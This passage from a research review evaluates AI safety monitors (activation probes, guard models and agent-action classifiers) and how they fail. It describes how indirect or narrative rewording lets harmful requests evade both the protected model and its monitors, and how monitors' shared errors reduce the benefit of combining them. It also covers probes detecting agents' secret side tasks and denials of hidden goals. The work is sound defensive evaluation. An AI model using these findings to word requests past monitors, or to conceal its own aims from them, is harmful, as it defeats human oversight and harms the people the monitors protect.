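| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 29% |

Much of the advantage disappeared for two models, but the probe on the largest model kept all of it. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they don't flag prompts at random. Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. But the OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some harmful prompts may be labeled harmless, and vice versa.

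A probe could beat a word count by this margin without recognising intent. A word count trained on 450 prompts has no information about a word it hasn't seen, but a language model represents "murder" and "kill" similarly, so a probe trained on one alarming word could also respond to another. Such a probe would do more than count words, but it would still wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain new alarming words, as these probes often did.

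Thresholds transferred poorly too. A threshold that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. An operator would need to reset the threshold for each new source of prompts, even if the scores still ranked prompts well.

### Larger and more varied training sets

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages and several tones and styles. Its first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so McKenzie and colleagues changed the procedure and removed examples with the most misleading words. A classifier based on word counts still labeled the training data with 88.9% accuracy, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes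 and "whiskers" for low stakes.

Words predicted most labels in the probe's training data, but the probe still had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets, including medical reports and social media posts. A word-count classifier trained on the same data did much worse, so the probe had learned something that transferred better than vocabulary.

The probe relied partly on keywords. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question with "emergency" removed. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using such a probe as a first filter, then checking the cases it flags with a monitor that uses more compute.

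To address this problem, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind included harmless prompts that resemble attacks when training and testing their probes for cyberattack requests. One such prompt asks how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Security experts curated and labeled these prompts. The researchers' selected probe scores short stretches of a prompt separately and uses the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere in a long prompt doesn't dilute the score of a harmful passage.

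| Error | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags harmless prompts that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

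On short prompts, the selected probe caught as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with half the false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This would be hard to do using security vocabulary alone. But rewriting an attack as a narrative raised the probe's miss rate from 8.6% to 42.5%, about twice Gemini's, so the probe seems to depend more on how explicitly a request is worded. The main comparison is with Gemini models, so it is unclear how well a classifier using only word counts would do on these test sets.

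*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has the largest training set. Its probes detect statements that a model believes to be false. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the answer "Yes" or "No". Either answer can be honest or false depending on the conversation before it, so the final word alone doesn't determine the label.

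Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents carrying out secret side tasks, a setting very different from most of the training data. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and read the activations at the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly above the best text monitors' 0.977 and 0.976. The text monitors didn't have access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

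The probes on the three largest models kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Even the smallest training sets included all 28 kinds, so the improvement didn't come from adding new kinds.

In another of their tests, two fine-tuned models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other, so no word count could tell them apart. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe might have picked up some other difference between the models, so a second test compared denials from the same model, some about a goal it had and some about goals it didn't have. Across the eight models tested this way, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one.

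The second test rules out a difference between models as the explanation, but the denials concerned different goals, so their wording could vary. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that wording alone explains the results. But they don't show that a probe was necessary. Comparing the model's own probabilities for an admission and a denial worked about as well (median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe).

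### Probes, training sets or benchmarks

Probes and word counts often score about the same because word counts alone already score high. That doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues' probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones from a new source. Those probes had learned patterns that didn't transfer to that source.

Training set size doesn't fully explain the different results either, since Tsatsos used 450 prompts, fewer than Wang and colleagues often had, and still clearly beat the text-only classifiers. The content of the prompts probably matters more. Wang and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with ordinary instructions or trivia questions, which rarely use the same words, so a probe could separate them without learning anything about harm. XSTest puts the alarming words in both classes. The lookalike prompts in Google's training data and HaloGuard's paired examples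 for guard models serve the same purpose.

*Telling FIBS* provides the best evidence that more examples also help, but it measures how accurately probes detect deception, not how much they rely on words. Its probes also had the advantage of an inserted question, which makes the language model represent an answer. Wang and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt itself, without such a question, although the same models could identify harm when asked. The question may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies.

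Probes don't seem bound to rely on words, since several beat word counts on unfamiliar material. But every probe is limited to what the language model has already computed. To test the other explanations directly, researchers could train the same probe on sets of increasing size, once with alarming words only in the harmful prompts and once with them in both harmful and harmless prompts, and then compare it with a word count on prompts from a new source.

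## Seven safety monitors and how plainly a request is worded

Google's probe for cyberattack requests seemed to depend on how openly a request states its aim. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and found that all of them respond to this cue, called explicitness. The model they protect responds to it too, refusing blunt requests but often answering the same requests when they are worded indirectly. The monitors therefore tend to miss the requests that the model would answer, which are the only ones where a monitor makes a difference.

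### Three wordings of the same request

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it neutrally, and the blunt version states it outright, sometimes adding that the act is illegal or naming whom it would hurt. One version was always the original text, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked that the versions asked for the same thing and differed enough in explicitness.

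Two people checked 100 of these sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% by chance. They departed from the intended order mostly by ranking the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The comparison between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the comparison between direct and blunt wording.

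The protected model was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. It replied to every version eight times, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer one. Karne calls these flipped requests.

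Four of the monitors are guard models that read only the prompt: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before it gives a verdict. The other three read Gemma's activations. One is a linear probe on the last token of the request, and another is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The third is Latent Guard, from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It checks whether the activations at the end of a request are more similar to the average for known harmful prompts or to the average for known harmless ones.

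Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept that threshold for all three wordings.

### Flag rates and missed requests

The first three columns of figures cover all 647 requests. The next two split the indirect versions into those Gemma refused and those it answered.

| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Caught, indirect and refused | Caught, indirect and answered | Flipped requests missed (of 344) |
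|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

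Every monitor flags more requests as the wording becomes blunter. Length doesn't explain this, because the median falls from 46 tokens for indirect versions to 20 for direct ones, then rises to 32 for blunt ones. Other differences between the versions could contribute. Many indirect versions use a hypothetical or fictional frame, so explicitness here combines several related cues. A language model also wrote nearly all of the indirect versions but only about half of the blunt ones.

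Among the indirect versions, every monitor catches a larger share of the requests that Gemma refuses than of those it answers, but Gemma may be answering the milder ones. When Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm, the four guards together still caught refused requests more often in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can also vary within a category, so the flipped requests are better evidence, because the request stays the same and only the wording changes. With a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, 470 requests flipped, and the best guard missed 195 of them.

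### High AUROC, low recall

WildGuard has an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests and the attention probe has 0.92, but both miss about half of these requests at their thresholds. If every harmful request scored higher than exactly 95% of ordinary prompts, a monitor's AUROC would be 0.95, but it would flag none of them because its threshold is at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary prompts.

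*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a similar gap in monitors for AI agents. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of target cases with a false-positive budget of 5%.

Recall on an ordinary benchmark can also hide the problem. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. A monitor that caught 30% of those 60 and 95% of the other 587 would have an overall recall of 89%, yet it would miss 70% of the requests that matter, the ones Gemma answered. Measuring recall on answered requests requires sampling the protected model's replies first, and the result applies only to that model.

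If operators loosen the threshold so that the monitors are allowed to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard misses 39 of the flipped requests instead of 177, but Llama Guard 3 still misses 272. Few operators could accept that many false alarms.

### Whether indirect requests are milder

A guard might be right to pass an indirect request if it asks for something milder. To test this, Karne graded Gemma's answers to the flipped requests against the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two people read a sample of 200 answers and judged that nearly all gave usable help with the original request. Indirect wording therefore mostly got Gemma to give the help that the blunt wording asked for.

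This establishes what the model disclosed, but not what a guard should infer from the prompt alone. Explicit wording, like a keyword, can be fair evidence about the sender, although anyone who knows about the monitor can reword a request. The wording also matters less when the answer would be dangerous whoever received it.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether people can recognise the harm in indirect wording. They gave robot-control models ordinary kitchen tasks with a harmful reason, again at three levels of explicitness. Human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the indirect instructions, while Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged at most 6%. Karne and Balaji conclude that most of the gap comes from the guards' failure rather than from ambiguity in the instructions.

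But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the harmless control instructions, and the guards flagged none of those. Karne and Balaji then tried thresholds that flagged about 10% of a separate set of harmless robot instructions. At WildGuard's new threshold, only 13% of runs with an indirect harmful instruction completed the task without being flagged, and 5 of the 51 controls were flagged. This is close to the annotators' performance, so WildGuard's failure came largely from its strict threshold. The results were worse for Qwen3Guard (33%, with 13 controls flagged) and Llama Guard 3 (62%).

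### Changing the guard's state but not the text

The rewrites change several things at once, so Karne also tested explicitness by steering Qwen3Guard. The steering vector was the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, calculated on half the requests. Karne added it at eight layers while the guard read indirect requests from the other half, limited to those Gemma answers. A full step is the average distance between the two versions.

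| Vector added | No step | Half step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt | 26% flagged | 91% | 100% |
| Indirect to blunt, with the guard's harm direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless prompts | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random vector of the same size | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The first row is partly circular, like Laubrock's steering test, because Qwen3Guard already flags 99% of blunt requests. The third row is stronger evidence because Karne calculated its vector from three versions of 450 harmless prompts. That vector contains only a change of style, yet it turned most verdicts to "unsafe".

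The guard might not flag all blunt text, since bluntness may count only when the topic is already suspicious. Steering harmless prompts in the same way would test this. The experiment also covers only one guard, and removing one harm direction may leave other information about harm in place.

Gemma's own activations show a similar pattern. Karne measured how far each request lies along the direction from harmless to harmful prompts, in standard deviations of the ordinary prompts. Latent Guard's threshold corresponds to about 2.1 on this scale. Indirect requests that Gemma refuses average 3.1, and those it answers average 1.2. For the flipped requests, the softer version that Gemma answers is 3.8 lower than the blunt version.

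Latent Guard was based on the premise that the model's internal reading of harm would stay high even when the model fails to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without lowering this reading. That may be true of jailbreaks that add text around a harmful request, but softening the wording of the request itself lowers both the refusal signal and the reading of harm.

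### Combining monitors

Operators often run several monitors and flag a prompt if any of them does. Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. If they miss the same requests, both miss 30%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

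P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For two miss rates of 30%, this is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that both miss 19.5%.

Karne's best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Of the 344 flipped requests, WildGuard alone missed 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. If these misses had been independent, the pair would have missed 79, but it missed 108, which implies a correlation of about 0.34. The pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. With its threshold loosened to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, only eight more than the pair.

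When Karne limited the pair to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts in total, the pair missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184 at that limit. Averaging the pair's two scores reduced its misses to 133, but averaging did not beat the best single monitor for any of the other 20 pairs.

Shared failures are only part of the reason. Each monitor in a pair also needs a stricter threshold to stay within a joint limit of 1%, so it misses more. Even if their misses had been independent, the best pair would have missed 149 at that limit, only slightly fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

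These figures also understate the effect of the shared cue, because most flipped requests are indirect and so vary little in explicitness. In a set of half indirect and half blunt requests, Llama Guard 3 would miss 45.5% and Qwen3Guard 30.5%, based on Karne's flag rates. Both would miss the same 14% of requests if their misses were independent across the whole set, but 25.5% if their misses were independent only within each half, because both monitors do badly on the same half.

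Using monitors from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, this share rose slightly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

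### Training on matched wordings

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. The table gives its recall on the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answers, along with two kinds of false alarm. For XSTest, the table uses only the 250 safe prompts. The last column is average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources. Karne reset every version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

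| Fine-tuning data | Indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
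| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | About 2% | 8.3% | 44% |

Karne's introduction reports recall after training as 0.98, while the abstract reports 0.89. The higher figure comes from training on three wordings of harmful requests but only ordinary harmless prompts. Indirect wording then appeared mostly in prompts labeled unsafe, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. It flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings nearly removed these false alarms but lowered recall to 0.89.

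Adding the OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are labeled safe, taught the guard a new shortcut: treating indirect requests as safe. Such examples, called hard negatives, had helped with keyword shortcuts in other filters. But OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect requests close to a harmful topic, and people who try to talk a model into helping write in much the same way. With these prompts labeled safe, the guard's recall on persuasive harmful requests fell from 36% to 3.5%, and its gain on other sources disappeared. When the harmful training requests had only their original wording, no training examples countered this shortcut, and the guard caught 4% of the indirect requests.

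The last version added 450 harmless prompts containing alarming words, each in three wordings, and a penalty for changing the guard's earlier verdicts on harmless text. These additions halved the false alarms on XSTest to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of the indirect requests, but its recall on persuasive requests fell by 13 points. The same training also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false alarms. Matched wordings raised its recall on the indirect requests from 5% to 90%, but false alarms on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 30%, or to 13% with the additions.

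The test requests came from the same rewriting procedure as the training requests, so the gain on other sources, which is modest, is a better measure of the guard's general improvement. Without fine-tuning, letting Qwen3Guard flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1% raises recall on other sources from 44% to 53%, nearly as much as fine-tuning on matched wordings does. At this threshold it flags only 1.6% of the XSTest prompts, but it catches only 45% of the indirect requests.

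### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

A monitor that reads a model's activations may detect harm or only that the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to determine which by testing 38 monitors on each of 15 models. They used 2,248 reworded prompts, including persuasive versions of harmful requests and alarming versions of harmless ones. They treated each model's refusals as a detector and set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

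The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, reading the end of the request, caught 23%. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none, and in every model it ranked prompts less accurately than a word count did. Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5%. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had found Latent Guard comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks.

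When Latent Guard instead read the last position before the reply, it caught 44%. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues compared models A and B on the prompts that only one of them refused. They calculated how well A's monitor predicted A's refusals and how well B's monitor predicted B's:

disagreement statistic = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

If the two monitors agree on the score for every prompt, the statistic is exactly zero. B refuses exactly the prompts that A answers, so a score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 predicts B's with 0.3. A positive value means each monitor follows its own model's decision. The median was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The second value is close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal.

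The better monitor was therefore mostly detecting the model's decision whether to refuse. It could still catch more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, partly because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that didn't use the set phrases. Counting refusals accurately would make the model's own behaviour a stronger baseline.

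Mishra and colleagues think Karne's explanation fits monitors that read the end of the request, where the wording drives the score. The explanation is simpler for a monitor that reads just before the reply. Because it reads the model's decision to answer, it misses the requests that the model answers.

Jev, a separate and more capable model, did better. It is a commercial decision model that returns a probability instead of text, and it requires a paid call for every prompt. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 67% of the harmful prompts, including 52% of those the protected model had answered. Wording affected it too. At its own threshold, it missed 46% of the harmful requests it had caught in plain form when they were framed persuasively.

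## An audit of guards that approve an agent's actions

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a command line or a payment service. Some operators have a guard approve each call before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier has been the default guard on individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers caught only 13.6%.

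Any such figure depends on the test records, and some records contain cues that predict the right answer but have little to do with danger. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for such cues in three public sets of records and tested whether guards respond to them. Both work at Kontext, which provides software for controlling what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

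### Three levels of evidence

The audit divides each record into a suspected cue, z, and everything else that matters for judging the action, s. The label y is safe or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then ask three questions:

1. Does the cue predict the labels? A deliberately crude rule r sees only the cue, and its score is the AUROC or F1 of r(z) against y.
2. Does the cue go with the guard's decisions? The measure is P(block | cue present) − P(block | cue absent), among comparable records.
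3. Does changing only the cue change the decision? The measure is P(block | s, edited cue) − P(block | s, original cue), averaged over the records.

If a guard always gives the same answer to the same input, they answer the last question by measuring the share of its decisions that flip.

A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next. A cue can predict the labels even if the guard never sees it. A guard can block records with the cue more often because those records also contain real signs of danger. Even a yes to the last question doesn't prove that the guard uses a shortcut, because editing the cue may also change the record's meaning, and the guard may then be right to change its decision.

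### Command length and tool names

LinuxArena contains records of AI agents working in live software environments, some doing honest work and some carrying out an attack. After removing duplicates, Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 576 records with shell commands, including 176 attacks. The attacks tended to have shorter commands, and average command length alone separated them from honest work with an AUROC of 0.910.

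As with word counts on safety benchmarks, this describes the data, not any monitor. In a subset of 270 records, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 caught 43% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, while flagging commands by length caught 23%. The monitor was doing more than measuring length, since it still had an AUROC of 0.896 among records with commands of similar length, compared with 0.607 for length itself.

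The other two sets come from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) and consist of individually labeled steps from the records of two agent-safety benchmarks. A step is one proposed tool call, together with the user's request and everything that has happened so far. AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps from tasks in which an attacker may have planted instructions in the text the agent reads. AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps from tasks in which the user may have asked for something harmful. Mou and colleagues also trained a guard model, TS-Guard, on other records of this kind.

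In AgentDojo-Traj, 40 of the 51 tools appear only in safe steps or only in unsafe ones. A lookup table that gives each tool its most common label therefore reaches an F1 of 0.901 when the training and test steps come from the same domains. The benchmark has four domains, including banking. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger built the table from three domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each domain, its F1 fell to 0.495.

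This test, called a domain holdout, is hard for a lookup table because only 17% of the test steps used a tool that also occurred in the other domains. The table labeled all the other steps safe, missing the 209 unsafe ones among them. It also failed on familiar tools, where it wrongly labeled 64 of the 68 safe steps unsafe. Its balanced accuracy there (the average of its accuracy on safe steps and on unsafe steps) was 0.508, barely better than guessing. Its F1 on the same steps was still fairly high, at 0.797, because two thirds of them were unsafe.

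Real detectors also score lower on datasets or attack types left out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts from 18 datasets. For one language model, the probes' AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split of the data, where 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of types not in the training data.

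### Steps and interactions

In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps count as unsafe, so labeling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836. TS-Guard's F1 of 0.902 is not much better.

The steps come from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps each and the 125 harmless ones average 1.6, so most of the steps come from harmful interactions. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell to 0.719.

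The different mix of safe and unsafe cases is enough to explain the drop in TS-Guard's F1. The guard didn't become any worse at telling the two apart. It blocks about 97% of unsafe steps and 46% of safe ones. If the same rates applied to whole interactions, it would correctly block about 70 of the 72 harmful ones and wrongly block about 58 of the 125 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.70.

When interactions have equal weight, TS-Guard's balanced accuracy rises slightly, from 0.754 to 0.776. Its lead over the rule that calls everything unsafe also grows, because that rule's F1 falls to 0.54. Operators should count interactions to estimate how many tasks a guard will disrupt, and steps to estimate how many tool calls it will get wrong.

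### A marker that goes with blocking

None of this shows which input features the guards themselves use. AgentHarm-Traj includes 16 groups of steps with the same tool and arguments but different labels, because the context differs. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 for the unsafe steps in these groups and 0.41 for the safe ones, so it must use more than the tool call.

A more plausible cue is the pair of INFORMATION tags that AgentDojo puts around planted instructions. These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps in AgentDojo-Traj and 321 of the 868 safe steps. In those 321 steps, the agent has read the planted text but proposes a harmless action.

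Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven guards blocked safe steps with and without the marker. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of the marked steps and 0.4% of the unmarked ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points. For the other six guards, the gap was between 3.6 and 10.5 points.

Haiku may have been responding to the planted instructions rather than the tags around them. Mou and colleagues found that many guards flag harmless actions when a planted instruction appears in the history. GPT-4o, for example, caught every unsafe step in AgentDojo-Traj but raised so many false alarms that its F1 was only 0.57.

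### Why the test needs repeats and a placebo

To find out whether Haiku relies on the tags, researchers have to change them and run it again. But hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

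Some models change their verdicts between identical runs more often than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on the same inputs at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

Suppose a guard always gives the same answer on 56 of 64 steps and has a 50% chance of blocking each of the other eight. If a researcher makes an edit that has no effect and calls the guard once on each version, the two answers will differ on about four steps, so the edit will appear to flip about 6.25% of the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the guards in the audit, behaved much like this. Its answers to the original and edited versions differed 6.25% to 7.29% of the time, and its answers to identical inputs differed just as often.

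The change in the share of steps blocked is a better measure, because random flips go in both directions and tend to cancel. In the example, the standard error of this change is 3.1 percentage points with one call per version and 1.8 with three.

Some researchers instead subtract the rate of random flips from the rate of flips after an edit, as Lukassen and colleagues did with judges, but this can hide a real effect. Suppose the edit raises the chance of a block on the eight uncertain steps from 50% to 90%. One original call and one edited call will still differ half the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), as often as two original calls. The subtraction gives zero, although the share of the 64 steps that the guard blocks has risen by 5 percentage points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore report disagreement on identical inputs separately.

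Because even irrelevant changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers, the audit includes a placebo edit that changes only the record's spacing and line breaks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also interleaved the calls for the original and edited versions. If they had run all the originals first and the provider had then changed its system, any resulting shift in the answers would have looked like an effect of the edits.

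### Renaming the marker and the tools

The test used 64 steps from AgentDojo-Traj that contain the marker, eight safe and eight unsafe from each domain. One edit renamed the tags from INFORMATION to UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT. Another replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description. Haiku and Luna judged every version three times, for 960 calls each. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of steps blocked.

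| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% range for Haiku | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker renamed | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 | 0.00 |
| Tool names replaced | +11.46 | 2.69 to 20.59 | +1.04 |
| Placebo | −1.56 | −6.78 to 2.78 | +1.04 |

Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves Haiku's two effects at −6.77 and +13.02 points. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger made both edits at once, the effects largely cancelled, leaving a change of −2.60 points.

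Haiku blocked all the unsafe steps in every version, so the edits affected only its false alarms. It blocked 53% of the safe steps in their original form (73% accuracy across all 64 steps), 36% with the marker renamed (82% accuracy) and 76% with the tool names replaced (62% accuracy). False alarms are a problem for this kind of guard. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row.

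Luna blocked marked safe steps 10.5 points more often than unmarked ones, but renaming the marker had no measurable effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested a compressed copy of TS-Guard that always gives the same answer to the same input. The copy changed 3 of 64 decisions when they renamed the marker and 3 of 63 when they replaced the tool names.

Even in Haiku, renaming the marker lowered blocking of safe steps by only 17 points, compared with a 74-point gap between marked and unmarked steps. But the renamed tags still surround the same planted text, so the edit tests only the effect of the marker's wording, not the effect of having a marker at all.

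### Whether the edits changed only the cue

The effects in Haiku come from a few cases. Renaming the marker made Haiku block six of the 32 safe steps less often and none more often, while replacing the tool names made it block nine more often and two less often. The 64 steps were not a random sample, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku because it had the largest gap of the seven guards, so its results are probably not typical. Luna's results don't prove that it ignores the marker, because the 95% range extends about 3 points in each direction.

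A more serious limitation is that nobody checked whether people would consider the edited steps equivalent to the originals. Unlike the swapped labels in the experiments on judges, the marker is informative. It shows that a passage came from outside, and the new name makes this much clearer, so a guard that gets better at recognising harmless actions after the change may be using the marker correctly. Replacing INFORMATION with an equally vague word would better test whether the wording matters.

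Replacing the tool names also removes information. A name that begins with "send" or "delete" indicates what the tool does, so a guard can reasonably be more cautious about a tool with a meaningless name, even if the description is still there.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy that judges apply to agents' records. They used a rewording only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and exceptions. The share of verdicts that Haiku 4.5 changed was 3.6 percentage points higher after these rewordings than between identical calls. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front had the largest effect, at 6.4 points.

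GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess in the same test, but it changed 6.3% of its verdicts between identical calls, so the subtraction could have hidden an effect. This is much less of a concern for Haiku, which changed only 0.7%.

A program can also verify that an edit preserves what an action does. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote 1,938 proposed tool calls as shell commands, then used a program to convert each command back and confirm that it contained the same tool and arguments. On the AgentDojo steps, the rewriting raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate from 8% to 29%, and raised the rates of three other specialised guards by 27 to 47 percentage points. The rate for StepGuard, a fifth specialised guard, hardly changed, and the rates for five general-purpose models changed by at most 2.5 points.

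These shell commands specify the same actions as the original calls, so a guard that understood them would have no reason to block more of them, even if it might reasonably be more suspicious of shell commands in general because a shell can do almost anything. TS-Guard's increase in blocking is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than Haiku's response to the renamed marker. It also shows that a guard can be stable under one edit but not another, since TS-Guard had changed few decisions in the audit. Converting the commands back to the original calls before the guard reads them removes the problem here, but that wouldn't work for the arbitrary code that agents often write.
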